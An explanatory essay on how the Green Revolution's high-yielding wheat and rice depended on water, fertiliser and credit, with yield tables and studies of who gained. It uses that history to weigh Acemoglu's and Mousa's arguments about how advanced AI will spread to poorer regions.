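# The Green Revolution's dependence on water, fertiliser and credit as a precedent for the spread of advanced AI to poorer regions

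## What was the Green Revolution, and why is it compared with the spread of AI?

The Green Revolution was the rapid rise in grain harvests across much of Asia and Latin America from the 1960s, when farmers adopted new kinds of wheat and rice together with more fertiliser and better-controlled water. These high-yielding varieties, or HYVs, could turn water and fertiliser into more grain than older types could. Most of the early ones were semi-dwarfs, with short, stiff stems that stay upright under a heavy head of grain. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021), a statistical study of 90 developing countries, estimates that HYVs raised food-crop yields by 44 percent between 1965 and 2010. It also estimates that a ten-year delay in the Green Revolution would have left income per person in those countries 17 percent lower in 2010.

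Food production jumped almost at once in the irrigated rice lands of Asia and in the main wheat regions, while other parts of the developing world got little from the early breeding work. This unevenness interests people who write about AI in poorer countries. Some see the Green Revolution as an example to follow, and others use it to predict who will miss out on AI.

### Wheat from Mexico, rice from the Philippines

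The wheat came from a research programme that the Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, was funding in Mexico by the late 1940s. Its breeders first worked on resistance to leaf rust, a crop disease, and released a resistant variety in 1948. The short stems came later, and Hargrove and Coffman (2006), in *Breeding History*, trace them to Norin 10, a Japanese dwarf wheat. A geneticist with the American occupation forces sent Norin 10 seeds to Washington State University in 1946. Orville Vogel, a breeder there, passed on seeds carrying the dwarfing gene to Norman Borlaug, who led the Mexican wheat work and later won the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

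Borlaug took Mexican semi-dwarf wheat seed to India in 1963. Two years later India released two of the varieties to its farmers, and Pakistan did much the same around then. Gollin and colleagues report that by 1970 farmers in Bangladesh, India, Nepal and Pakistan had planted nearly 10 million hectares with high-yielding varieties of wheat. By 1977–78 that area had doubled, to roughly two-thirds of all wheat land in those countries.

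Rice breeders had no comparable programme to build on. Colonial research had favoured sugar and other export crops, and around 1960 India's national rice programme was making a few dozen crosses a year. China had already bred semi-dwarf rice, but hardly anyone outside the country knew. In 1960 the Ford and Rockefeller foundations set up the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) at Los Baños in the Philippines, which averaged more than 2,500 crosses a year in its early years. Its wheat and maize counterpart, CIMMYT, grew out of the Mexican programme, and Gollin and colleagues date its founding to 1967. The donors wanted to prevent famine, and with the Cold War under way they also feared that hungry peasants would turn to revolution.

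IRRI's first great success was a rice called IR8. According to the institute's own timeline, Rice Today's *Changing the world with seeds*, IRRI made the cross in 1962, selected the winning plant in 1964, began trials with other countries in 1965 and announced the release on 28 November 1966. Gollin and colleagues also date the first crosses to 1962 in one passage, but in another they say that rice breeding at IRRI started in 1965, which is probably the date of the trials.

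Who bred IR8 matters here because one of the arguments about AI depends on it. Peter Jennings, whom the Rockefeller Foundation had trained in rice, chose as parents Peta, a tall Indonesian variety, and Dee-geo-woo-gen, a dwarf from Taiwan. Te-Tzu Chang, a Taiwanese geneticist, had drawn the breeders' attention to the Taiwanese dwarfs. A quarter of the second-generation plants were short, so Jennings inferred that a single gene controlled the trait and that breeding a usable semi-dwarf would be fairly easy. Henry Beachell, a breeder from Texas, then selected the plant from which IR8 descends. Robert Chandler, IRRI's first director, thought that any prize for IR8 should go jointly to Jennings, Beachell and Chang.

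Surajit De Datta, a young Indian agronomist, ran trials in 1966 in which IR8 averaged 9.4 tonnes per hectare, while Philippine farms averaged about one. This comparison overstates the seed's contribution, because De Datta was looking for the highest yield under the best possible management and the national figure came from ordinary fields. Valenzuela (2026), in IRRI's obituary of Jennings, gives a range of 5 to 10 tonnes, and only "under favorable conditions".

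Farmers still wanted IR8. Hargrove and Coffman write that in the second half of 1966, 2,359 farmers from 48 of the country's 56 provinces travelled to IRRI by bus, bicycle and foot to collect seed. The rice was not very nice to eat, and its grain was chalky, broke in the mill and hardened as it cooled. IRRI's seed committee knew this but released it because Asia was short of rice. IRRI gave its breeding material to anyone who asked, and farmers could save seed from a good crop and sell or give it to neighbours. In 1967 an Indian farmer, Nekkanti Subba Rao, supervised a demonstration planting of about 2,000 hectares in Andhra Pradesh, and IR8 soon spread across India.

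HYVs of other crops came much later. There were few for barley, sorghum and millet before the 1980s, and those for most root crops came later still. Gollin and colleagues say this was largely because scientists in rich countries had studied wheat, rice and maize for decades but had hardly studied cassava or millet. So a region could miss the early Green Revolution either because its farmers lacked the water and fertiliser that the new seeds needed, or because there were no new seeds for the crops they grew.

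### Complements, diffusion and frontier AI

Economists call water and fertiliser *complements* to the new seeds. A complement raises the gain from a technology when the two are used together. Credit was an indirect complement, since it let farmers buy fertiliser months before the harvest that would pay for it. The complements usually proposed for AI are electricity, an internet connection, data in the local language, and people able to act on what the system produces. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes AI's complements as "the foundations that allow AI to be used safely and effectively", which covers safety as well as output.

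*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from its first users to others. The World Bank estimates that steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, whereas middle-income countries supplied half of the traffic to ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, within six months of its launch. Traffic is a count of visits, so it shows that people in those countries tried ChatGPT, but not how much they did with it or how they benefited. The figure for middle-income countries also excludes the poorest countries.

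*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, as opposed to systems built for one job, such as forecasting the monsoon. A clinic that waits three years for today's best model will get one that is no longer at the frontier. Whether that matters depends on the job, because many useful tools are far less capable than frontier models.

### Acemoglu's case for a "Green Revolution for AI"

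Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, held up the Green Revolution as a model in an April 2020 essay for Project Syndicate. The essay appeared more than two years before ChatGPT, and the AI he had in mind recognised images, made predictions and processed language, mostly for a few very large companies.

In his account, the American technology giants, along with Alibaba and Baidu in China, made most of the investment in AI research, and their business models drew them towards automating work that people do. Most developing countries have abundant labour and scarce capital, so machines that replace workers save a resource these countries already have plenty of. Economists in the 1970s and 1980s called this "inappropriate technology". Rich countries have little reason to invent methods that use more labour, so he argues that, without intervention, technical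 change will suit poor countries less and less.

Seeds are another example of this mismatch. Varieties and chemicals developed for temperate farms may be of little use in the tropics. According to Acemoglu, the Green Revolution overcame this because leaders and researchers in developing countries set out to create crops that suited their own needs. Western foundations paid and Western scientists such as Borlaug helped, but most of the "intellectual leadership" was local. Acemoglu wants poorer countries to decide in the same way what they need from AI, with money and coordination from bodies such as the United Nations. He suggests education, health care, and advice for farmers and small manufacturers. He also wants the United States and Western Europe to steer their own research towards tools that assist workers. He concedes that all this will be difficult, because "demagogues and autocrats"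 run many of the governments concerned.

Acemoglu makes a small mistake in crediting IR8 to De Datta and another Indian scientist, Gurdev Singh Khush, working with Westerners such as Beachell. De Datta ran his yield trials two years after Beachell had selected the plant, and Khush joined IRRI only in 1967, after IR8's release. Someone defending Acemoglu could instead cite Chang, the Asian parent varieties and the national programmes that tested the line.

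The argument therefore needs historical evidence about who set the breeding goals, who adapted the seeds to local soils and pests, and whether crops designed without local involvement did worse. Gollin and colleagues credit the initial technology almost entirely to international institutes. They also describe national programmes adapting it to local conditions, though with breeding material that came largely from those institutes. Anyone who uses the Green Revolution as a model has to say whether leadership means developing the initial technology or adapting it locally.

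Applying the argument to AI requires evidence that imported systems fit poorer countries badly or displace their workers, that locally directed systems do better, and that public money can change what gets built. Acemoglu gives fertiliser and irrigation only one sentence and treats suitable technology as what is scarce.

### Mousa's case that AI will favour those already well placed

In *AI won't be the next leapfrog miracle*, an essay from the newsletter Under Development, Deena Mousa (2026) uses the same history to argue for lower expectations of AI. Mousa runs grantmaking on AI, global health and economic growth at the funder Coefficient Giving, according to the Roots of Progress Institute's *Deena Mousa* page. The "leapfrog" in the title refers to the mobile phone, which spread to about half of sub-Saharan Africa's adults within two decades, although very few had ever had a landline.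 She argues that mobile money worked because it suited its setting and relieved the binding constraint, the shortage that was holding people back. She expects AI to meet these two conditions much less often.

She starts with the complements that AI needs and poorer regions often lack. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity, and some 60 percent of the region's population live within range of mobile broadband but do not use it. Where there is power and a device, a model trained on foreign data may still be inaccurate, or a firm may be unable to reorganise its work around the model's advice. Daniel Björkegren of Columbia University similarly argues in *The intelligence is plenty but the workers are few* that the complements to advanced AI, including data, are scarcer in many poorer countries.

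Mousa then asks how much work there is for AI to improve. AI helps most with office and knowledge work, but in low-income countries about 57 percent of workers are in agriculture and a third in services, compared with 3 percent and 74 percent in high-income countries. Few jobs there are at risk, but for the same reason there is no boom to expect.

Even a tool that works well may not supply what people most lack. A model that spots a tumour changes little where chemotherapy is unaffordable and radiotherapy machines are rare. Mousa first cites the Green Revolution to make this point. Yields went up, but some smallholders saw little reliable rise in income because they lacked credit or somewhere to sell. She returns to it when she asks who gains, citing a review of studies which found that inequality rose between farms and between regions, even though the seeds were in principle open to all.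 She sets this finding alongside usage figures for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Singapore's use is about 4.6 times what its share of population would predict, India's 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. She adds that the largest returns will go to the countries that own the frontier models.

She does not cite the Green Revolution to make her point about complements, even though the parallel is closest there. Her conclusion is narrower than the title might suggest. She argues that most of the gain from AI will go to places that already have wealth and skills, not that AI will make poor countries poorer in absolute terms.

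One objection Mousa answers is that a sufficiently useful technology might attract investment in its own complements, as valuable seeds might justify a new canal. She replies that shortages come several at a time, so fixing one achieves little, and that electricity has been useful for 140 years without reaching everyone. Another objection is that the gap is temporary, since the new seeds did eventually reach small farmers, but she replies that a delay can lock in the advantages of those who went first. A reader, Toby Tremlett, asked whether nurses with AI might leapfrog general practitioners. If that works, it is a real counterexample, because it would show that AI can replace a missing complement (the trained doctor) as well as depend on others.

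The warning holds only if the historical record shows that farmers without water, fertiliser and credit gained little, and that the early winners stayed ahead. Economists have long disputed the second point as it applies to large and small farms. For AI, the best evidence would compare the same tool with and without a given complement and measure what users gained over several years. The Claude figures don't provide this evidence because they record how much people use one company's product.

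In a later essay, *What can poor countries sell in the AI age?*, Mousa comes closer to Acemoglu, arguing that AI endangers the manufacturing and service exports through which poor countries have tried to grow. Both writers fear for the value of cheap labour, but they differ over what poor countries lack. Mousa sees them in the position of a farmer in 1970 who had good land and access to semi-dwarf wheat, but could get little from it without irrigation. Acemoglu's view is closer to the case of a millet grower who had water from a canal but no improved seed to plant. The World Bank expects poorer countries to face both problems with AI, and advises them to adapt existing models to local languages and institutions while they keep investing in electricity, internet access and schools.

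## Why did the new seeds need water and fertiliser?

A cereal plant with plenty of nitrogen grows more shoots and leaves, a taller stem and a heavier head of grain. The stem of a tall variety bends or snaps under this weight, usually in wind or rain, and the plant falls over, which agronomists call *lodging*. Grain on a fallen plant fills poorly, and some of it rots. A farmer who gave tall rice more than a fairly low dose of nitrogen could therefore pay for the fertiliser and harvest less.

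In *Adoption, Spread, and Production Impact of Modern Rice Varieties in Asia*, Herdt and Capule (1983) put the maximum yield of the older rices of South and Southeast Asia at about 3 tonnes per hectare, however much fertiliser, irrigation and care they received. Farmers therefore had little reason to buy fertiliser. In the late 1950s, rice farmers in most developing Asian countries applied less than 5 kilograms of it per hectare, according to *The Rice Economy of Asia*, a 1980s reference work.

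### What a shorter stem changes

Cereal stems lengthen in response to gibberellin, a growth hormone, and the dwarfing genes interfere with this. Semi-dwarf wheats carry a mutant form of either the Rht-B1 or the Rht-D1 gene (Rht means "reduced height"), which makes them respond only weakly to the hormone, as *'Green revolution' genes encode mutant gibberellin response modulators* (1999) explains. In rice the gene is sd1. *Semidwarf (sd-1), "green revolution" rice, contains a defective gibberellin 20-oxidase gene* (2002) proposes that the mutation disables an enzyme needed to make gibberellin, leaving the growing stem short of it. Peter Jennings had inferred the existence of this single gene from his plots at IRRI.

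A plant that builds less straw can put more of its growth into grain. Agronomists track this with the harvest index, the grain's share of the whole plant's weight. The direct gain is modest. Jobson, Johnston and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of the Wheat Rht-B1b Semi-Dwarfing Allele on Photosynthesis*, report that the wheat genes reduce the plant's height by 20 percent and add 5 to 10 percent to its grain, though the seeds are smaller and contain less protein. Shorter plants also don't always yield more, since *Reduced Height (Rht) Alleles Affect Wheat Grain Quality* found the highest yields at around 80 centimetres in six experiments on wheats between 30 and 110 centimetres tall.

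The bigger gain comes when the farmer adds nitrogen, because the short plant stays upright. The dwarfing genes don't make wheat better at absorbing nitrogen. *Allele mining of TaGRF-2D gene 5'-UTR in Triticum aestivum and Aegilops tauschii* cites experiments in which semi-dwarf lines took up less nitrogen than otherwise similar tall lines and responded less to high doses. Presumably such results depend on whether the tall plants fall over. A breeder's semi-dwarf also differs from an old tall wheat in many other genes.

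Heavy fertilising also made fields of IR8 lush, which suited insects and diseases. IRRI bred resistance into its later rices, starting with IR20.

### Yields with and without nitrogen

Agronomists describe the response to fertiliser with a curve:

Y = a + bF + cF²

Y is the yield and F the fertiliser, both in kilograms per hectare. The constant a is the yield with no fertiliser at all, and b is roughly what the first kilogram adds. Because c is negative, each further kilogram adds less, until the yield peaks and starts to fall. *The Rice Economy of Asia* collects such curves, mainly for nitrogen, from trials across Asia. Its wet-season curves imply these rice yields at four doses of nitrogen, all in kilograms per hectare:

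| Country | Rice | No nitrogen | 30 kg | 60 kg | 90 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | HYV | 3,337 | 4,110 | 4,562 | 4,694 |
| | Traditional | 2,873 | 2,797 | 2,719 | 2,640 |
| India | HYV | 3,444 | 3,935 | 4,321 | 4,603 |
| | Traditional | 3,169 | 3,459 | 3,599 | 3,587 |
| Bangladesh | HYV | 2,036 | 2,772 | 3,199 | 3,316 |
| | Traditional | 1,437 | 1,954 | 2,162 | 2,060 |
| Thailand | HYV | 2,385 | 2,852 | 3,191 | 3,403 |
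| | Traditional | 2,615 | 2,859 | 3,001 | 3,043 |

The two kinds of rice did not always grow side by side, so differences between sites may explain part of the gap. The Philippine and Indian figures come from experiment stations, while those for Bangladesh come from more than 8,000 trials in farmers' fields.

Without nitrogen, the HYVs had higher average yields in three countries and a lower average yield in Thailand. Individual results varied, with the HYV having the higher unfertilised yield in 53 of 80 comparisons from India and the Philippines.

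Parikh (1980), in *HYV and Fertilizers*, found a more uniform result. He used over 15,000 trials that the Indian Council of Agricultural Research ran on ordinary farms, where farmers sowed small plots with the seed and fertiliser they were given and otherwise worked as usual. He could compare HYVs with local varieties in nine zones for wheat and five for rice. In all 14, the best HYV yielded more than the local varieties when neither received fertiliser, although in one wheat zone only the HYV was irrigated. Picking the best HYV in each zone slightly overstates the new seed's advantage, though a well-informed farmer would make the same choice.

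The evidence for wheat is similar. Ortiz-Monasterio, Sayre and colleagues (1997), in *Genetic progress in wheat yield and nitrogen use efficiency*, grew two tall and eight semi-dwarf wheats in Mexico's Yaqui Valley for three years. CIMMYT had produced all ten, and the Mexican government had released them between 1950 and 1985. For each later year of release, yields were 32 kilograms per hectare higher with no nitrogen, and 43, 59 and 89 kilograms higher with 75, 150 and 300 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. This trend includes decades of breeding after the first semi-dwarfs, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the short stem. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the common belief that semi-dwarfs need more nitrogen than the wheats they replaced.

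Without fertiliser, the new seed usually did somewhat better than the old, and in some places worse, but its yields were not especially high. In Bangladesh, an unfertilised high-yielding variety (HYV) yielded less than a traditional rice given 60 kilograms of nitrogen. Herdt and Capule preferred the term "modern variety" because the new rices might not be high-yielding without a high level of inputs.

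On the Thai curves, the HYV yields more than the traditional variety only above about 31 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare. In the late 1970s, Thai farmers were applying only about 10 kilograms of fertiliser nutrients per hectare of rice, and at that dose the traditional variety yields about 150 kilograms more per hectare. *The Rice Economy of Asia* suggests that the HYVs' low yield without fertiliser may help explain why Thai farmers were slow to adopt them.

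The curves also show why a farmer with the new seed would want to buy more fertiliser. Adding nitrogen is profitable as long as the extra rice from the last kilogram is worth more than that kilogram costs. For the Philippines, the book assumes that a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as seven kilograms of rice. At that price, the Indian curves imply that a farmer would stop at about 31 kilograms per hectare on traditional rice and about 96 on an HYV.

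### The gain from using both

Two inputs are complements if the gain from using them together is greater than the sum of the gains from using each alone. Let Y₀₀ be the yield with neither the new seed nor fertiliser, Y₁₀ the yield with the seed only, Y₀₁ with fertiliser only, and Y₁₁ with both. Seed and fertiliser are complements if

Y₁₁ − Y₀₀ > (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) + (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀)

This is the same as requiring that the new seed add more grain to a fertilised field than to an unfertilised one. At 60 kilograms of nitrogen, the trial curves give these gains over unfertilised traditional rice, in kilograms per hectare:

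| Country | HYV alone | Nitrogen alone | Both | Extra from the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 599 | 725 | 1,762 | 438 |
| India | 275 | 430 | 1,152 | 447 |
| Thailand | −230 | 386 | 576 | 420 |
| Philippines | 464 | −154 | 1,689 | 1,379 |

In Bangladesh, the gains from the new seed alone and from fertiliser alone add up to 1,324 kilograms, but a farmer who used both gained 1,762, so 438 kilograms came from combining them. The extra gain was almost the same in India and Thailand, although the seed alone performed quite differently there. In the Philippines, traditional rice yielded less when given nitrogen, and the combination accounts for over four-fifths of the gain.

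Parikh doubted that the complementarity between HYVs and fertiliser mattered much on Indian farms. If it were strong, he reasoned, the best dose of fertiliser should be higher for the HYV than for the local variety. He compared the two for nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium in each of his 14 zones, which gave 42 comparisons. The best dose was higher for the HYV in 18, lower in 11 and the same in 13. The test is blunt because many of the "best" doses were just the largest tested, and because the count gives potassium the same weight as nitrogen, to which rice responds far more.

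But Parikh limited his claim to the small amounts of fertiliser that Indian farmers used, and the curves support him at those amounts. In Bangladesh the combination added about 7 kilograms of rice for each kilogram of nitrogen. At 10 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, that is about 70 kilograms of rice, which a farmer might not notice. At 60 kilograms, the combination accounts for a quarter of the total gain. Filipino farmers who used fertiliser were between these levels. They averaged 32 kilograms of nitrogen and phosphorus per hectare, a third of the recommended rate, according to Atkinson and Kunkel's *High-Yielding Varieties of Rice in the Philippines*.

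### Why farmers needed to control the water

Rice of any variety yields most with about 6 millimetres of water a day, and the yield drops quickly below that. A plant short of water also uses nitrogen poorly. Farmers with unreliable water often could not risk buying fertiliser, and without it they lost most of the new seed's advantage.

Irrigation also let farmers grow rice in the dry season, when there is more sun. Monsoon cloud cuts the light that plants need to turn nitrogen into grain. In trials reported in *The Rice Economy of Asia*, the best dose of nitrogen raised HYV yields by about 1,200 kilograms per hectare in the wet season and 3,100 in the dry season, compared with 300 and 700 for traditional rices. The dry-season advantage disappears if the field runs short of water.

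The new rices fitted this calendar better. Most traditional varieties flower in October or November no matter when the farmer plants them, so a crop sown with the early rains could take 180 days. IR8 took 150 days in any season, and IR36, a later variety, took 110, which left time for another crop. In the Philippines, a high-yielding variety with ideal irrigation yielded five times as much over the two seasons as rain-fed traditional rice.

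Too much water was also a problem, because short plants do badly in deep floods. Herdt and Capule report that semi-dwarf rices had little or no advantage where the water regularly stood deeper than 30 centimetres. Bangladesh has a lot of such land. In 1979–80 its farmers planted HYVs on more than 60 percent of the winter rice area, which they mostly irrigated with pumps, but on less than 15 percent of the rice area in each of the other two seasons.

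The new seeds also made canals more valuable. *The Rice Economy of Asia* reports that irrigation in the Philippines in 1970 had an estimated annual return of 18 percent with traditional rice and 32 percent with high-yielding varieties. The second estimate also assumes much more fertiliser, so the difference reflects both the seeds and the fertiliser. According to the book, the new varieties largely spurred the growth of Asia's irrigated area. This somewhat supports the objection Mousa considers, that a useful enough technology attracts investment in its complements. But building the canals took public money, engineers and years of work, and delays of several years were common.

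It is hard to say how much of the extra harvest was due to the seed, because seed, fertiliser and water each did more in combination with the others. Rice output in eight Asian countries grew by about 117 million tonnes between 1965 and 1980. Herdt and Capule estimated the effects of high-yielding varieties (HYVs), fertiliser and irrigation by resetting them to their 1965 levels in a model. The three separate effects added up to more than their joint effect, because each estimate included some of the gain from the combination. Scaled down to match the joint effect, they came to 27 million tonnes for HYVs, 29 million for fertiliser and 34 million for irrigation, with other causes making up the rest of the growth. These figures depend on how the shared gain is divided.

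### Credit, and the cost of a failed crop

Farmers had to buy fertiliser before they could sell the harvest, so those without savings needed a loan. In the Bangladesh trials, a farmer who could not borrow would have gained 599 kilograms of rice per hectare by switching seeds alone. With a loan for 60 kilograms of nitrogen, the farmer would have gained 1,762 kilograms. At the price used above, the nitrogen costs as much as 420 kilograms of rice, which leaves 1,342. Before interest, the loan is therefore worth 743 kilograms of rice to a farmer with the new seed, compared with 305 to a farmer with traditional seed.

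If the crop fails, the farmer still owes the 420 kilograms plus interest. That is nearly 30 percent of what the field would have yielded in a normal year with the old seed and no fertiliser. In the trials, HYVs generally had steadier yields and a steadier response to nitrogen than traditional rices, so the same spending on fertiliser was less likely to be wasted. But farmers had good reason to spend more on an HYV, and so had more to lose. Some tenants risked less because, under certain sharing contracts, the landlord paid part of the input costs and took less rent after a bad harvest.

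Sen (1971), in *Opportunities in the Green Revolution*, argued that the problem of credit for small farmers was overplayed. He argued that a family with an acre or so of irrigated land needed very little cash, and that if fertiliser returned 300 or 400 percent, they would find the money, from a moneylender if necessary. He pointed out that 5.5 percent of the smallest Indian farms were already using fertiliser around 1960, compared with about 9 percent of all farms.

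Those figures predate the new seeds, and they mostly show that hardly anyone was using fertiliser. The returns Sen assumed also look high. In the Bangladesh example, the profit is about 177 percent of the cost, which still makes borrowing well worthwhile in an average year. His argument is weaker for bad years, when a moneylender's interest matters most.

The *East and South Asia and the Pacific (ESAP) Report*, a review of agricultural science and development, repeats the activist Vandana Shiva's suggestion that the new technology contributed to debt and suicide among Indian farmers on marginal land. It cites the need for capital, the cost of buying seed each year and the danger of uniform crops in a drought as reasons. The need for capital fits the arithmetic above, but the cost of yearly seed does not fit the early HYVs of wheat and rice, because farmers could save their seed. The review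 does not measure how much any of the three contributed.

### Complement or essential input?

A complement is essential if the technology brings no gain without it. In the notation above, fertiliser is essential to the new seed if Y₁₀ is no greater than Y₀₀. Nitrogen was essential in the Thai trials, where unfertilised HYVs yielded less than the traditional rice. In Bangladesh, India and the Philippines, it was a complement but not essential.

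Whether the new seeds needed controlled water is harder to settle. Sen thought they did, and wrote that the new inputs' dependence on water ruled them out on land that relied on rain. He was right about deeply flooded fields. But Burma had only about 850,000 hectares of irrigated rice around 1980, and Herdt and Capule report that its farmers planted 1.5 million hectares of high-yielding varieties in 1980–81. Many of those hectares must have relied on rain, yet the national figures show no fall in yields, though Herdt and Capule wanted several more years of data before trusting that season's high yields. Rain that falls at the right times can evidently replace some irrigation.

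If water or fertiliser is essential, the seed should stop spreading where the canals or fertiliser shops stop, and farmers beyond that line get nothing from it. A government that hands out seed alone would then waste its money. If they are only complements, farmers on poorer land may also adopt the seed and gain something, while those with the full package gain more and pull further ahead. In the trials, the seed alone produced roughly a third of the full gain in Bangladesh and a quarter in India and the Philippines. This partly supports the warning Mousa draws from the Green Revolution. Farmers without the complements gained much less, but they still gained something, except in Thailand and the flooded fields.

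Whether the seed yields more without fertiliser also affects the order in which help can come. Parikh pointed out that if it does, a farmer can plant it this year and buy fertiliser with the extra income before the next season. Agronomists objected that a bigger harvest takes more nutrients out of the soil, so the second year's yield would fall. Parikh replied that nutrient loss should depend on the whole plant, and that a semi-dwarf may produce more grain without producing more plant matter overall. In any case, he said, the farmer would have had the first year's profit. The trials he used could not settle the matter because they did not grow unfertilised HYVs on the same plots for several seasons.

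## Which farmers and regions gained?

Economists call semi-dwarf wheat *scale-neutral* because, with the same water and fertiliser, it can give the same gain per hectare on a farm of any size. Many social scientists in the 1970s still concluded that large farmers had taken most of the gain, because small farmers could not afford the water and fertiliser.

### The critics' argument

Hazell and Ramasamy (1991), in *The Green Revolution Reconsidered*, count Francine Frankel, Keith Griffin and Andrew Pearse among the critics who thought the new seeds had made the countryside more unequal, and perhaps poorer. Orr (2012), in *Why were So Many Social Scientists Wrong about the Green Revolution?*, summarises the usual argument that the seed itself did not favour big farmers, but that small farmers needed credit to buy the inputs, and big farmers took over the cooperatives meant to lend to them.

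Sharecroppers also had to give half the crop to the landlord while paying for all the inputs. In the Bangladesh trials, a loan for nitrogen was worth 743 kilograms of rice per hectare, before interest, to an owner growing a high-yielding variety. It would have been worth only about 160 kilograms to a sharecropper on these terms.

The critics expected big farmers to evict their sharecroppers and farm with hired labour, then buy machines to reduce the labour they hired. They also expected big farmers to buy up their smaller neighbours' land. In Orr's paraphrase, hoping that the poor would benefit was like expecting water to run uphill, given how unequally land was held to begin with.

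Farmers' gains can be measured in absolute terms or in proportion to their incomes. Suppose two farmers in the Bangladesh example both adopt the full combination of seed and nitrogen, which is worth 1,342 kilograms of rice per hectare after paying for the nitrogen. A farmer with one hectare gains 1.3 tonnes, and a farmer with ten hectares gains 13.4. Their farm incomes may rise by the same percentage, but the gap between them grows by 12 tonnes. Hardly anyone disputes that large farmers gained more in absolute terms. The dispute is over whether they also gained more in proportion, and whether their gains came at small farmers' expense.

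### Who adopted first, and who adopted in the end

The early surveys in India support the critics. Prahladachar (1982), in *Income Distribution Effects of Green Revolution in India*, reviews two analyses of them. Lockwood, Mukherjee and Shand used government surveys from 1967 to 1970 on wheat, rice, maize, sorghum and pearl millet, and found that the share of farmers who had adopted a high-yielding variety rose with farm size for every crop in every year. Schluter and Mellor found a statistically significant relationship of the same kind in 17 of 20 areas that research centres had studied, and small farmers were not significantly ahead in adoption in any area.

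Within a few years, the gap in adoption between large and small farmers had faded in many places. In Punjab, nearly all farmers, large and small, were growing high-yielding varieties by 1969–70. A survey of 25,000 farmers in 1975–76 found no clear relationship between farm size and the area planted with high-yielding rice in 14 of 17 Indian states. For Bangladesh, Orr compares early village studies with later surveys. In one of the early studies, 14 percent of small farmers and 73 percent of large farmers had adopted the new rice varieties. In a 1987–88 survey of 62 villages across almost the whole country, the figures were 70 and 76 percent.

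Small farmers had good reason to wait, since a failed crop would hurt them more and they could watch their larger neighbours try the seed first. Once they adopted it, they did not always use it less intensively than large farmers. Schluter and Mellor found that small farmers in India generally planted a larger share of their rice land with high-yielding varieties (HYVs) than large farmers did, though the reverse was true for wheat.

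But small farmers did not catch up everywhere. Prahladachar describes a village in West Godavari, in southern India, where rice fields were irrigated by canal and farmers with more than four hectares were still ahead in 1972. The researchers attributed this to small farmers' lack of money and to poorly working markets for inputs. In some other districts, farmers who could not get a loan from a bank or cooperative were paying moneylenders and landlords 18 to 40 percent interest. Subbarao (1983), in *Technology Gap and the Emerging Size-Productivity Relationships*, proposed that farm size mattered less where such institutions worked well. Punjab and West Godavari fit this idea. It also supports part of the critics' case, because a seed that worked equally well on small and large farms could still favour large farmers wherever only they could get the water, fertiliser and credit it needed.

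The dates and places of the research also affected the verdict. Freebairn (1995), in *Did the Green Revolution Concentrate Incomes?*, treated research reports as data, but any tally of this literature is limited because so much of it comes from a few years and places. Prahladachar notes that most Indian studies drew on the first few years of the new seeds, and mainly on districts where the government was running an intensive farming programme. In Bangladesh, researchers had made 127 village studies by 1988, and 65 percent of them were in five of the 19 districts. An accurate report on 1970 could therefore mislead readers about 1985, and adding more reports from the same period would not correct the error.

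Orr gives the example of Betsy Hartmann and James Boyce's *A Quiet Violence*, a well-known account of a village in north-western Bangladesh. The biggest landlord there used a new deep well to raise his yields, put up rents and buy land from small farmers. Hartmann and Boyce thought the same was happening in thousands of villages. A survey of the region five years later found that small farmers had fair access to the wells, except in the district where Hartmann and Boyce had worked.

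By the end of the 1980s some critics had changed their minds, most prominently the economist Michael Lipton. Orr calls Lipton's 1989 book with Richard Longhurst a "recantation". Lipton pointed out that later varieties suited small farms better than the first HYVs had. The early critics may therefore have been partly right about the first seeds.

### Did the large farmers pull ahead?

Much of the critics' evidence came from the Yaqui Valley in Mexico, one of the first places to grow semi-dwarf wheat. Cynthia Hewitt de Alcántara, who worked there around 1971, concluded that 80 percent of the farmers on land-reform holdings, called *ejidos*, had given up control of their land. The official bank had delivered inputs late or delivered the wrong ones, and the farmers had fallen into debt and rented their fields to large-scale farmers.

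Ten years later Derek Byerlee surveyed more than 100 farmers in the same valley. Byerlee and Harrington (1983), in *New Wheat Varieties and Small Farmers*, report that at most 20 percent of the *ejido* farmers were renting out land, and that large farmers' yields were only about 10 percent higher. They also went back to Hewitt de Alcántara's own figures, which show that *ejido* yields rose from 0.8 tonnes per hectare in the early 1940s to 3.7 in 1970, though they fell behind those of private farms.

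Byerlee and Harrington, who worked for CIMMYT, the institute that bred the wheat, thought she had overstated the problem. Yet part of their explanation supports her. The small farmers of the Yaqui Valley eventually did well partly because the government changed the institutions that had been failing them. In 1976 it expropriated about 30 percent of the private land held by the largest farmers, and by 1981 the credit system had improved.

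The best-known attempt to measure incomes before and after comes from North Arcot, a poor rice-growing district in South India where the average farm had about one hectare. A team from Cambridge and Madras universities surveyed 11 villages there in 1973–74. It found HYVs on only 13 percent of the rice area, against an official figure of 39 percent. Hazell and Ramasamy's team returned to the same villages in 1982–83, when the share was over 90 percent, and interviewed 345 households. That turned out to be a year of severe drought, so they went back again in 1983–84, this time to the five villages with the least reliable water. Average household incomes in those five villages, in rupees at 1973–74 prices, were:

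| Household | 1973–74 | 1983–84 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice farm of up to 1 hectare | 1,199 | 2,286 | +91% |
| Rice farm of over 1 hectare | 2,764 | 3,268 | +18% |
| Farm without rice | 1,732 | 2,032 | +17% |
| Landless labourers | 935 | 2,102 | +125% |
| Not in agriculture | 1,187 | 1,837 | +55% |

These figures are weaker evidence against the critics than they appear. The average for larger rice farms in 1973–74 comes from five households, and the averages for small farms come from 15 households in the first year and 11 in the last. Rainfall was also 35 percent below normal in the first year and 15 percent above normal in the last. Using a model of the regional economy to adjust for the weather, Hazell and Ramasamy estimated that the Green Revolution had raised the incomes of farmers and landless labourers by about 30 percent, and those of households outside agriculture by about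 20 percent.

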